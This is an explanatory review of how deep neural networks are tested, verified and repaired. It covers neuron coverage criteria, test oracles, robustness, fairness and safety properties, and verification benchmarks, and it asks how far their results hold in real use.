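# Evaluating Testing and Repair Methods for Deep Neural Networks: What They Check and Whether Results Hold in Real Systems

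## What do testing and repairing a neural network involve?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned from examples during training, and only a little on rules a programmer wrote. Testing a network means running it on chosen inputs to find wrong behaviour, and repairing it means changing it so that the wrong behaviour stops. Both are ordinary in software engineering but came late to neural networks. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 144 papers on testing machine-learning systems and found that 85% of the work had appeared since 2016.

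A classifier that reads handwritten digits might identify 4,895 of 5,000 test images correctly, an accuracy of 97.9%. Each of the 105 wrong outputs is a misprediction. A fault is the cause of a misprediction, such as a coding error, a bad training setting or unsuitable data, and one fault can produce many mispredictions. Anyone with labelled images can count mispredictions, but counting faults requires identifying them first, which causes much of the difficulty in judging test and repair methods.

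### Layers, weights and data

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, describes a network that reads digits. It has 784 input neurons, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image, followed by a "hidden" layer of 15 neurons and an output layer of ten, one per digit. Each hidden or output neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and another number called its bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation.

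A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network with two inputs, set to 0 and 1, and all biases at zero. A neuron with weights 4 and 1 gets the sum 4×0 + 1×1 = 1, so its activation is 1. A neuron with weights 0 and −2 gets the sum −2, so its activation is 0 and it adds nothing to the next layer's sums. The output neuron with the highest value determines the label.

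Developers set the weights by training the network rather than choosing them by hand. Even the small digit reader has 11,910 weights and 25 biases. Training repeatedly measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the gap.

Developers divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the weights on the training set, compare variants of the model on the validation set (for instance, with more or fewer hidden neurons), and then use the test set to estimate how the chosen model will do on future data. University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* advises against trying many alternatives on the test set, because the best score would then partly reflect luck with those particular images. MNIST, a collection of digits used in many of this field's experiments, has 60,000 training images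 and 10,000 test images, and the test images come from a different group of 250 writers. Even when the test set played no part in choosing the model, it gives only an estimate of the true error rate. With 105 errors in 5,000 images, sampling alone leaves that rate uncertain by about 0.4 of a percentage point either way, assuming future digits look like the test images.

### Why covering the code says little

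Testers of ordinary software often start by checking code coverage, the share of the program's lines that run when they try it on a set of inputs, called a test suite. A bug in a line that no test runs will stay hidden. This check is nearly useless for a trained network because every image goes through all of the code, which is a short series of multiplications and additions. The network's ability to distinguish a 3 from an 8 depends on its weights.

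In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code in each of their fifteen networks but never activated more than 34% of a network's neurons. In three large image classifiers, the inputs activated 1.5% or less. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input, as a better measure. Their comparison shows that full neuron coverage is much harder to reach than full line coverage, but it doesn't show whether increasing neuron coverage exposes more mistakes, which later researchers had to investigate.

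DeepXplore, the tool, starts from an unlabelled image to which several networks give the same label. It picks one network at random and alters the image in small steps, lowering that network's confidence in the shared label while keeping the other networks' confidence high. Meanwhile it picks a neuron that no test has yet activated and pushes its output up. The quantity it maximises is

(sum of the other networks' confidence in the label) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence) + λ₂ × (the inactive neuron's output),

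where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the aims. The calculus that trains a network also gives the direction of each step, except that here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Constraints keep the result plausible, for example by allowing only a uniform brightening or darkening. The search ends once the networks disagree. From 2,000 starting images it produced 1,073, 1,968 and 827 disagreements for three digit networks of 52, 148 and 268 neurons.

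Neuron coverage was the first coverage measure designed for neural networks, and other tools soon borrowed from the design. Zhang and colleagues describe one of these tools, DLFuzz, which is still guided by neuron coverage but doesn't need a second network. It looks for tiny alterations to an image that change a single network's answer.

### Testing, verification and repair

A network may still have faults when a testing tool finds none. Verification aims to determine whether a property holds for a whole region of inputs. A property is a true-or-false statement about the network's behaviour, such as "no image within this distance of this 7 gets any label but 7". Given a network and a property, a verifier ideally returns a proof or a counterexample. *DeepSafe* (2017) ran a verifier on regions around ten clusters of similar MNIST images, with a limit of twelve hours per cluster. In eight clusters,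 the verifier found, for every wrong digit, an altered image on which that digit outscored the right one. In the other two, which were the densest, it found such images for all but one of the wrong digits.

The twelve hours spent on one cluster of small images suggests how much computing time a proof can take. Huang and colleagues note that even simple properties lead to NP-hard problems, for which the worst-case computing time grows explosively with the size of the network. They describe testing as a complement that scales to larger networks but gives no guarantee. A proof also covers only the property being checked. If the network reads a certain 7 as a 1, a proof that its output stays constant around that image shows that it makes the same mistake on all the images covered by the proof.

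Repair changes the model. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as taking a model and a set of its mispredictions and producing a new model that handles them correctly, either by retraining on better data or by correcting particular layers or neurons. It distinguishes this from program repair, which edits the source code that defines and trains the network. For the digit reader, model repair would start from the existing weights and alter some or all of them until the model read more of the 105 images correctly. Program repair would fix the training script, for example by lowering a learning rate that makes each training step far too large, before training continues or starts again. *Repairing DNN Architecture* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2023) studies program repair. One of the tools it examines, AutoTrainer,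 monitors a training run for known symptoms and tries standard remedies one after another, such as a new activation function or a smaller learning rate.

The difference matters for evaluation because a program repair often has a reference answer, while a weight repair has none. If a developer wrote the wrong loss function and someone pointed it out, for example, a proposed repair can be compared with the correction. Many different sets of weights could correct the errors on the same 105 images, and only their behaviour on other images distinguishes them.

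### Deciding what counts as wrong

All of this needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether an output is right. The labels serve as the oracle for the 5,000 test images, but a newly generated image has no label. Finding a substitute is called the oracle problem.

The usual oracle is a person who labels each input. People are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. Neural Networks and Deep Learning shows the 33 test digits that one of its better networks got wrong. Several are hard for a human to read, and the book's author thinks one officially labeled 8 looks like a 9, which is what the network answered. If the label is wrong and the network right in a few of the 105 mispredictions, a repair that makes the classifier match those labels makes it worse.

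DeepXplore compared the outputs of several networks, so nobody had to label the images. If three networks disagree about an image, at least one is wrong. Pei and colleagues trusted the majority to decide which one. This method misses any mistake that all the networks share. They thought such mistakes were rare because developers usually build and train networks independently. That reasoning is hard to accept for their own digit networks, which belonged to one family of designs and were trained on the same 60,000 images.

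The remaining option is a metamorphic relation, a rule that relates an input to an altered version of it. For example, shifting a digit one pixel to the left should not change its label, whatever that label is. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the idea to a 1998 report on ordinary software and emphasizes that someone can write the rule once and apply it to millions of unlabelled inputs. However, a network still passes if it misreads the original and shifted digits in the same way. Rules also have exceptions, such as a 6 that becomes a 9 when turned upside down, and these exceptions are common in language. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models and checked 937 of the reported violations by hand. Around 62% of those were real failures, and the rest were false alarms.

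### Which of the 105 matter?

Suppose a test method picks 300 of the 5,000 images without seeing their labels, and 60 of them turn out to be mispredictions. A random pick would have caught about six. This is a strong result, but it does not show that the method finds the important mistakes, because all 60 might be sevens with a crossbar, mispredicted because of the same fault. *TEASMA* (2023) argues against counting mispredictions for this reason, since two test suites can expose the same number of mispredictions but very different numbers of faults.

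*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tried to estimate the faults in a network by grouping similar mispredictions. For one digit-recognition network, it sorted 8,055 mispredictions from the training set and 1,215 from the test set into 85 clusters, each assumed to represent one fault. The grouping is plausible, but it is based on similarity. A stronger test would be to remove a suspected cause and see whether only that cluster of errors disappears.

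How much a mistake matters also depends on how the network is used. Banks use networks of this kind to read cheques, where a wrong leading digit costs far more than a wrong last one. Sevens with a crossbar may be common among the bank's customers but scarce in the test set. To show that a method finds the important mistakes, an evaluation would need a trustworthy oracle, some account of which errors share a cause, and figures for how often each kind of error occurs and how much harm it does. It would also need to compare the method with random selection of the same number of images.

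Showing that a repair removes them is harder still. If developers give the 105 images to a repair method and the new model gets all 105 right, it may only have memorised them. The repaired model has to be tested on fresh images, but You and colleagues point out that some earlier studies used part of the test data for repair or tuned their judgement to the test set. The evaluation must also count the errors a repair introduces. Suppose the old model again makes 105 errors on 5,000 fresh images, and the repair corrects 60 of them but causes 40 new ones. Accuracy rises from 97.9% to 98.3%, but one of the new errors could be on a customer's cheque. Finally, the method should do better than a simple alternative. When Kim and colleagues compared AutoTrainer with a random search through training settings, the random search did significantly better.

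### Four kinds of evidence

The weakest evidence for a testing or repair method is a proxy measure, a quantity that researchers hope correlates with finding or removing faults. Neuron coverage is the standard example. If a new test suite raises the digit network's coverage from 60% to 80%, more neurons have produced high outputs, but that doesn't yet show anything about the 105 mispredictions. Proxies remain popular because they are easy to compute and many need no labels.

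Planted faults are better because researchers know the cause and can check the result directly. They damage a network on purpose, producing a mutant, and see whether a test suite detects the damage or a repair method undoes it. However, the damage may not resemble anything that happens by accident. Kim and colleagues took 850 mutants from a tool that imitates mistakes developers have reported, discarded those whose accuracy had collapsed or barely dropped, and kept 25 after further selection. Each step is defensible, but the researchers' choices partly determine how difficult the benchmark is.

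A recent experiment shows how planted faults can make a method look more effective than it would be in practice. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tested whether the AI model Astra could repair damaged classifiers by correcting their weights directly. The classifiers identified twelve breeds, and had been damaged by training their last two layers on photographs with wrong breed names. On unseen photographs, Astra's corrections passed for 5 of 10 networks after half a round of faulty training and for 1 of 10 after eight rounds. Three programs that Astra wrote along the way did better when run on all the networks, and together repaired between 3 and 10 of the 10 at each level of damage. But Astra had been given the table of wrong names and a full description of the faulty training, information that an engineer whose digit reader fails on crossed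 sevens would not have at the start.

Real faults remove that doubt, though they are scarce and hard to collect. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gathered 89 faulty training programs from the programming forum Stack Overflow and reproduced the reported problem in 60. It then applied the accepted answer's fix to each of the 60 and reran the program to confirm that the fault was gone. Repair tools can be tested on these real faults, but the collection favours mistakes that somebody noticed and could describe in a forum post. It would probably never include a network that is 97.9% accurate but bad at recognising crossed sevens.

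The strongest evidence comes from outcomes in use. In an A/B test, a bank could send half its cheques to the old digit reader and half to the repaired one, then compare the number of misread amounts and the cost of correcting them. This catches problems that tests on stored images miss, such as lost data and delayed calls, which Zhang and colleagues mention. They also note that test data seldom represent future data well. But A/B testing is slow, it exposes customers to any faults the repair introduced, and a rare error may take months to appear in either half. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that research centred on offline testing, which judges a network's outputs on stored data.

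## Which properties do studies check, and how much of a network's behaviour do they cover?

To judge a network's behaviour wrong, researchers must first state a property that correct behaviour would have. They mostly use a handful of these properties, and the evidence needed to show a violation varies between them. A single altered image can prove that a digit reader isn't robust, but showing that a lending network approves one group less often than another takes many decisions.

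### The main properties

Correctness is the most familiar. Zhang and colleagues define it as a probability:

E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], for inputs x drawn from D.

Here h(x) is the network's label for x, c(x) is the true label, and D is the operational distribution, the mix of inputs the system receives in use. Nobody can calculate E(h) exactly, because most of those inputs have not occurred yet. The digit reader's 97.9% is an estimate of E(h).

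Local robustness concerns one input and everything close to it. A network is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a distance, usually the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 allows all 784 pixels of a digit image to become lighter or darker by up to 0.1 at once. If the network classifies x correctly but misclassifies an x′ within the radius, x′ is an adversarial example. The formula does not include the true label, but *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) uses a stricter version that requires the correct label throughout the region.

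Global robustness extends the idea to all pairs of nearby inputs. No useful classifier can give the same label to both inputs in every such pair, because two almost identical images on either side of the border between two labels get different answers. Zhang and colleagues' definition therefore limits the change in the output values but allows the label to change. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) classes global robustness as a hyperproperty, a property that relates several runs of the network to each other, which makes it a different problem for a verifier.

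Group fairness compares rates. One common version, demographic parity, requires

Pr[h(x) = approve | group A] = Pr[h(x) = approve | group B].

One definition of fairness requires equal approval rates across groups, so a network that approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B misses it by 15 percentage points. Another, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among applicants who would have repaid, and a network can pass one test and fail the other. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found no firm consensus on how to define fairness. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 100 papers. Some tools check individuals rather than groups. Themis, which Zhang and colleagues describe, searches for causal discrimination, where changing only a person's gender or race changes the decision. It found discrimination affecting up to 77.2% of the individuals in the datasets its developers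 tried.

Backward compatibility requires the new version of a network to get right everything the old version got right. A single new error violates it, so the useful measure is the negative flip rate, the share of all test inputs that were right before a repair and wrong after it. If a repair causes new errors on 40 of 5,000 test digits, the rate is 0.8%. The closest property that verifiers check is equivalence. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) specifies it for two networks with five inputs, requiring that their first outputs differ by at most 0.125 anywhere in the input space. That is too strict for judging a repair, since it would forbid large corrections as well as large mistakes.

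Finally, some properties come from the task itself. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe its 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons. A network receives five numbers (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to either side. The lowest score wins. According to Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the engineers who designed the software formulated the original rules. One of them forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*,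 give another in numbers:

if x₁ ≥ 55,947.691, x₄ ≥ 1,145 and x₅ ≤ 60, then y₁ is not the highest score.

Here x₁ is the distance, x₄ the aircraft's own speed, x₅ the intruder's speed and y₁ the score for "clear of conflict". The rule is that "clear of conflict" must not be ranked last when the intruder is far away and much slower. A network can satisfy this rule and still recommend an unnecessary turn.

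### How often researchers check each one

Zhang and colleagues' survey covered machine learning of every kind. It found that 38.7% of the papers tested correctness, 26.8% robustness or security, and 12.0% fairness. Privacy, efficiency and interpretability had fewer than six papers each. Huang and colleagues looked only at deep networks and reported that all the testing approaches they surveyed related to local robustness.

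The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verifiers, had 3,618 problems in 30 benchmarks. Each problem pairs a network with a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues don't total the problems by property, but their descriptions of the benchmarks allow a rough count. About 2,227 problems, or 62%, concern whether a classification or detection stays the same after a limited change to the input. The original ACAS Xu rules account for 186 problems, with four rules applied to all 45 networks and six more to one network each. Others concern error limits for database software, power-grid constraints and the stability of controllers. None of the described benchmarks tests group fairness or backward compatibility, but seven benchmarks, with 395 problems in total, have no description yet.

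Robustness is somewhat less dominant than the 62% suggests. Nearly half of those problems come from one benchmark of sentence classifiers. It has 1,080 problems because each takes at most 20 seconds and the organisers allow six hours per benchmark. Of the 23 benchmarks with descriptions, 11 deal entirely with robustness.

Alberti and colleagues say robustness is preferred because specifying the right output for images and text is often impractical, whereas the robustness formula works for almost any classifier. The contest's file format also contributed. Until 2026 it could refer to only one network at a time, which ruled out directly comparing an old version with a new one. The new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows several networks, and Ladner and colleagues hope it will encourage researchers to check harder properties.

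*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) asked practitioners which properties they test or should test. Of the 128 answers, about 19% were accuracy and about 6% were bias.

### What finitely many tests leave open

A test checks a property at one point, and a network can behave differently right beside it. Suppose a network has a single input between 0 and 1, and a tester tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Three ReLU neurons are enough to build the function

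b(x) = 100 × [ReLU(x − 0.54) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(x − 0.56)].

It equals zero at all eleven test points but rises to 1 at x = 0.55. If an output above 0.5 means "turn left", the network passes every test but still turns left for inputs in a narrow band between two test points. Spacing the points more closely shrinks the gaps without closing them, and there are soon too many tests to run. Testing every combination of eleven values for each of 784 pixels would take about 10⁸¹⁶ images.

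The example is artificial, but DeepSafe found altered MNIST images that show trained networks have such pockets too. These pockets can be hard to find. The 2026 competition included SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems, some with planted counterexamples that standard search methods struggle to find. One entrant, SobolBox, samples a region, refines the most promising points and reports that the property holds if the resulting output range excludes a violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

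Tests can support a statement about frequency. If 10,000 inputs drawn at random from the operational distribution all pass, the true failure rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. A bank that reads a million digits a day could still see 300 errors. (Whether a test suite exercises enough of a network's neurons is a separate matter.)

### How much space do the proofs cover?

A verifier can close the gaps inside a region, but the regions are tiny. For a 784-pixel image with values from 0 to 1, a robustness region of radius 0.1 is a box at most 0.2 wide in each of 784 directions. The whole input space is 1 wide in each. The box therefore fills at most

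0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁸

of the space. It usually fills much less, because most pixels in a digit image are already black and cannot get any darker. Proofs for all 10,000 MNIST test images would cover at most about 10⁻⁵⁴⁴.

For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the same arithmetic gives each box 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 of the space, so 3,125 boxes would fill it. Another competition benchmark, cersyve, can require its safety properties to hold throughout a bounded state space because its controllers have only two to six inputs. According to its developers, most existing benchmarks check only small regions around data or part of the state space.

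The figure of 10⁻⁵⁴⁴ is a poor guide to risk because it measures volume. Almost every point in the 784-dimensional space is an image that looks like television static, which nobody will ever submit to a digit reader. Cordeiro and colleagues rightly argue that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs that a network should never receive.

But the reply doesn't show that the boxes contain the inputs that matter. Shifting a 7 by one pixel changes some pixels along the edge of the stroke from black to nearly white. That change is many times larger than the radius, so the shifted 7 lies outside the box around the original, as will almost every 7 by a different writer. Even after 10,000 proofs, the boxes probably contain hardly any of the digits that customers will write.

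A better measure would be the probability that an input from the operational distribution falls inside at least one verified box. To estimate it, developers would need a new sample of inputs from where the system runs, collected independently of the images at the centres of the boxes and large enough to include rare inputs. They would also need labels to confirm that the verified answers are right. If the mix of inputs changed, for example because the bank opened branches in another country, they would have to sample again. Specifications rarely include such an estimate. Cordeiro and colleagues note that realistic inputs usually have no precise mathematical definition, so the common approach is to approximate them with small regions around the training data.

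Proofs about tiny boxes around test images can still support a statistical estimate for new images. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be robust and easy to verify. One network correctly classified 83.54% of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A verifier proved the network both correct and locally robust on 66.04% of the images at a radius of 2/255, and ran out of time on 6.58%. If future photographs come from the same source, the network should be correct and robust at this radius on at least about 66% of them, even though almost none will fall inside a box already checked. At a radius of 8/255, the corresponding network was correct on 57.19% of the images and provably robust on 35.49%.

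A robustness proof is most useful against attackers, who can start with an ordinary image and search similar images for one that the network gets wrong, instead of drawing inputs from the operational distribution. The proof rules out such mistakes near the image it covers.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Engineers could write rules for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A camera supplies only brightness values, so turning "brake if a pedestrian is ahead" into a formal property would require stating which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Nobody can do this, and a formula that did would make the network unnecessary. Huang and colleagues' definition of an error has the same problem. Under it, a network errs when its label for an input differs from a human judge's, and nobody can write the human's judgement as a formula.

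Local robustness avoids the difficulty by assuming that people would give the same label to every image in the box. This assumption fails when the box is too large. At a radius of 0.5, a grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies in the box around every image, so no network can be robust around both a 3 and an 8. The assumption is reasonable at a small radius, but the box then leaves out shifted, tilted and thicker digits that people also read easily.

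A useless network can also have these properties. A network that labels every image a 7 is perfectly robust. One that approves every loan satisfies demographic parity, and one that always advises a strong left turn never indicates that an oncoming aircraft is no threat. A robustness or safety result therefore means little without a measure of correctness.

Some benchmarks in the 2026 competition are designed to check properties closer to what people mean by correct behaviour. In one, a generator network draws camera images of a vehicle from its distance and four other numbers that vary the scene. The property is that a second network's estimate of the distance stays close to the distance given to the generator. Verifiers can handle five inputs much more easily than thousands of pixels, but the proof covers only vehicles as the generator draws them. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, uses scans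 of indoor scenes to work out how an object looks when the camera moves. It covers only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In an object-detection benchmark, the property holds if at least one of the network's detections still matches the original object, so a detector could pass while also reporting objects that aren't there.

The network in the proof can also differ from the program in use. Software often rescales inputs before the network receives them, and Alberti and colleagues point out that the usual property files don't specify this step. They add that most tools state properties in exact arithmetic while networks compute with rounded numbers.

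### Do small perturbations predict natural change?

Cameras in real use photograph fog, worn signs and unfamiliar streets. Research mostly tests robustness to tiny perturbations, which would matter less if that robustness predicted robustness to these real-world changes. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does, using classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared synthetic changes, which edit an image's pixels, with natural shifts, which arise without such editing.

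Robustness to the synthetic changes was at most weakly predictive of robustness to the natural ones. Taori and colleagues also argued that such comparisons must control for accuracy. A classifier that does better on the original photographs will often do better on new ones too, and researchers who ignore this would wrongly credit the difference to a robustness method. In their experiments, only training on more diverse data helped with several natural shifts, and it did not remove the problem.

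Later work is more encouraging about whether robustness to one large shift carries over to another. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, analysed over 100,000 models, produced with 26 methods on eight datasets. A model that improved on one shift tended to do well on others, and simple alterations of the training images gave the best overall results. But these shifts were changes such as a new visual setting or a misleading association in the training data, so the study doesn't show that resistance to adversarial examples also carries over to other shifts.

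Adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training data, can even make a network less robust to distribution shift, an earlier finding that *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on. One possible reason is that small perturbations cannot erase a large, stable cue such as the grass behind a cow. A network trained to ignore fragile details might rely more on the grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Conversely, features vulnerable to tiny adversarial changes are not necessarily brittle under other shifts, as *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out. Neither kind of robustness can substitute for the other, so an evaluation has to measure robustness to natural change directly, with data from the new conditions.

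Eraşcu and Postovan, who proposed the traffic-sign benchmark used in the 2026 competition, trained one network on German signs and then tested it on the sign types that Belgian and Chinese collections share with the German one. Its accuracy was 96.45% on the German test set, 88.17% on the Belgian and 81.50% on the Chinese. The competition's properties for that network cover three German images at five radii each, so proving all fifteen would not have revealed the drop.

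## How is a test suite's coverage of a network measured?

A bank that tests a digit-reading network on 5,000 images learns how many the network got wrong, but not whether the images exercised everything it might do in use. Researchers have proposed coverage criteria to estimate this. A coverage criterion lists things for the tests to exercise, and the score is usually the share exercised. For a network, the list can contain neurons, ranges of neuron outputs, pairs of neurons or kinds of input, rather than the lines of code used for ordinary software.

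*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers and found three main uses for coverage scores: judging whether a test suite is thorough enough, guiding programs that generate new tests, and choosing which unlabelled inputs to label. A score that guides test generation well can still be useless for deciding when to stop testing.

### Criteria for single neurons

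As a formula, neuron coverage is

NC = (neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test) / (all neurons),

where the tester chooses the threshold t. It distinguishes only two states, so an output just above t counts the same as one a hundred times larger. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, made finer distinctions with the help of the training data. They ran the whole training set through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest output. For k-multisection coverage, they divided that range into k equal sections:

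KMNC = (sections that the tests reach, summed over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons).

Outputs outside the training range count towards two other criteria, neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage:

NBC = (neurons that some test pushes above their range + neurons that some test pushes below it) / (2 × number of neurons),

SNAC = (neurons that some test pushes above their range) / (number of neurons).

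Ma and colleagues wanted both kinds of score because a network might make mistakes in its ordinary behaviour as well as in extreme cases.

Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training, k is 5, and four tests give outputs of 1, 3, 9 and 12. The sections are 0–2, 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 and 8–10. The tests reach three of the five (0–2, 2–4 and 8–10), so the neuron's multisection coverage is 60%. The output of 12 is above the training range, so it counts only as an upper-boundary case, which gives the neuron 1 out of 1 for strong activation and 1 out of 2 for boundary coverage. If this is a ReLU neuron, its output cannot fall below 0, so no test can cover the lower boundary.

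### How the settings change the score

The same four tests would give the neuron 100% coverage with two sections instead of five, and 30% with ten. Each test reaches at most one section per neuron, so high coverage with a large k requires a large test suite.

Real networks show the same effect. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, Ma and colleagues measured 64.5% for a small digit network called LeNet-1 at k = 1,000, and 37.3% at k = 10,000. Thresholds matter even more. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured neuron coverage on standard test sets for three digit networks and for ResNet20, which classifies small photographs:

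| Threshold | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 31.0% | 63.8% | 74.0% | 99.2% |
| 0.75 | 23.8% | 59.4% | 67.1% | 14.0% |

The threshold changes the networks' ranking as well as their scores. At a threshold of 0, LeNet-1 has the highest coverage of the three digit-recognition networks, and at 0.75 it has by far the lowest. A developer could report that a test suite covers ResNet20 almost completely or hardly at all, depending on which threshold they chose.

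A network's boundary coverage depends on where the boundaries are set. When Ma and colleagues moved each boundary outwards by one standard deviation of the neuron's outputs, LeNet-1's boundary coverage fell from 43.3% to 8.7%. Usman and colleagues reported 0.87% for a network of the same design on the same test images, without moving the boundaries. The two networks had different weights, and the groups apparently also counted neurons differently, since Ma and colleagues list 52 neurons while Usman and colleagues' percentages fit a total of 42.

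Coverage also depends on which layers are counted. Suppose a test suite activates 9 of a digit reader's 15 hidden neurons and all 10 of its output neurons. Coverage is 19/25, or 76%, if the output layer counts, and 9/15, or 60%, if it doesn't. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) counts only hidden neurons.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) write in *NPC* that it is difficult to choose a criterion's level of detail. A few inputs are enough for a high score if the criterion is too coarse, while one that is too fine requires a huge number of inputs, many of which make the network do almost the same thing. They instead find the neurons in each layer that contributed most to a decision, which together form a path through the network. They group similar paths from the training data and measure how far each test's path lies from its nearest group, but they still have to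 choose the number of groups.

### Neurons in combination

Some criteria compare neurons within a layer. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. Suppose a layer of four neurons gives outputs of 5, 2, 0 and 1 on one test and 4, 3, 0 and 6 on another. At k = 1 the tests cover two of the four neurons, and at k = 2 they cover three. Ma and colleagues also counted top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of the k most active neurons from every layer. In a large network nearly every image produces its own pattern. Their 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns in VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, even at k = 1, so the count added little information beyond the number of photographs.

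Other criteria measure whether one neuron affects another. They are based on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a strict standard for safety-critical software developed by NASA and used in aviation guidance. MC/DC requires tests to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4" is true when a = 5, b = 1 and c = 0. Changing only a to 2 makes it false, so these two tests show that the condition on a can change the outcome by itself.

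Sun and colleagues treat a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision. A neuron is on if its weighted sum is zero or more, and off otherwise. Two tests achieve sign-sign coverage of a pair of neurons if

- the earlier neuron switches between on and off,
- no other neuron in its layer switches, and
- the later neuron switches.

The score is the share of all such pairs that the tests cover. Sun and colleagues proved that full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, because a neuron that switches sign is on in one of the two tests.

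In Sun and colleagues' worked example, neurons A, B and C feed neuron D with weights 2, −7 and 1. On one test, A, B and C output 0.4, 0 and 0, so D's sum is 0.8. On another, they output 0, 2 and 0, so D's sum is −14. Between the two tests, A and D switch off, B stays on and C stays off, so the tests cover the pair A and D. Sun and colleagues regard this as evidence that A independently affects D, but D switched off because B's output rose from 0 to 2. If only A had changed, D's sum would have been 0, which still counts as on. A pair can therefore count as covered even when the earlier neuron did not cause the later one to switch, because the other neurons' values can change while their signs stay the same.

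Three variants replace one or both switches with a large change in value. Value-sign coverage requires the later neuron to switch when the earlier one's value changes but nothing in the earlier layer switches. Sign-value coverage requires a large change in the later neuron's value when only the earlier neuron switches. Value-value coverage requires both values to change without either neuron switching. The tester must decide what counts as large. Sun and colleagues required the later neuron's value to double for sign-value coverage and to grow fivefold for value-value coverage, and admit these choices were experimental. Usman and colleagues, who used groups of neurons instead of single ones, measured 5.8% for sign-sign coverage, 23.1% for value-sign, 63.5% for sign-value and 100% for value-value on LeNet-1's standard test set.

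### Distance from the training data

A test suite can also earn its score by ranging from familiar inputs to strange ones. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) defines how surprising an input is by comparing its activation trace, the list of outputs that it produces in the network's neurons, with the traces of the training data. In the distance-based version,

surprise = a / b,

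where a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace with the same predicted label, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one with a different label. If a = 2 and b = 4, the surprise is 0.5. If the new trace lies three times as far out, the surprise is 1.5. Another version estimates how densely the training traces fill the space around the new trace, and takes the negative logarithm of that density. To save computing time it uses only one layer, which the tester selects, and drops neurons whose output barely varies.

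Surprise coverage divides the range from 0 to an upper limit U into equal buckets and measures the share that contain at least one test's surprise value. Suppose five tests have surprise values of 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.7 and 5. With U = 2 and four buckets, the tests fill three buckets, or 75%, and the value of 5 falls outside the range. With U = 10 and four buckets, they fill only two, or 50%. Some limit is necessary because surprise has no maximum. A picture of a traffic sign would have a very high surprise value for a network that classifies animals, but it would be a pointless test.

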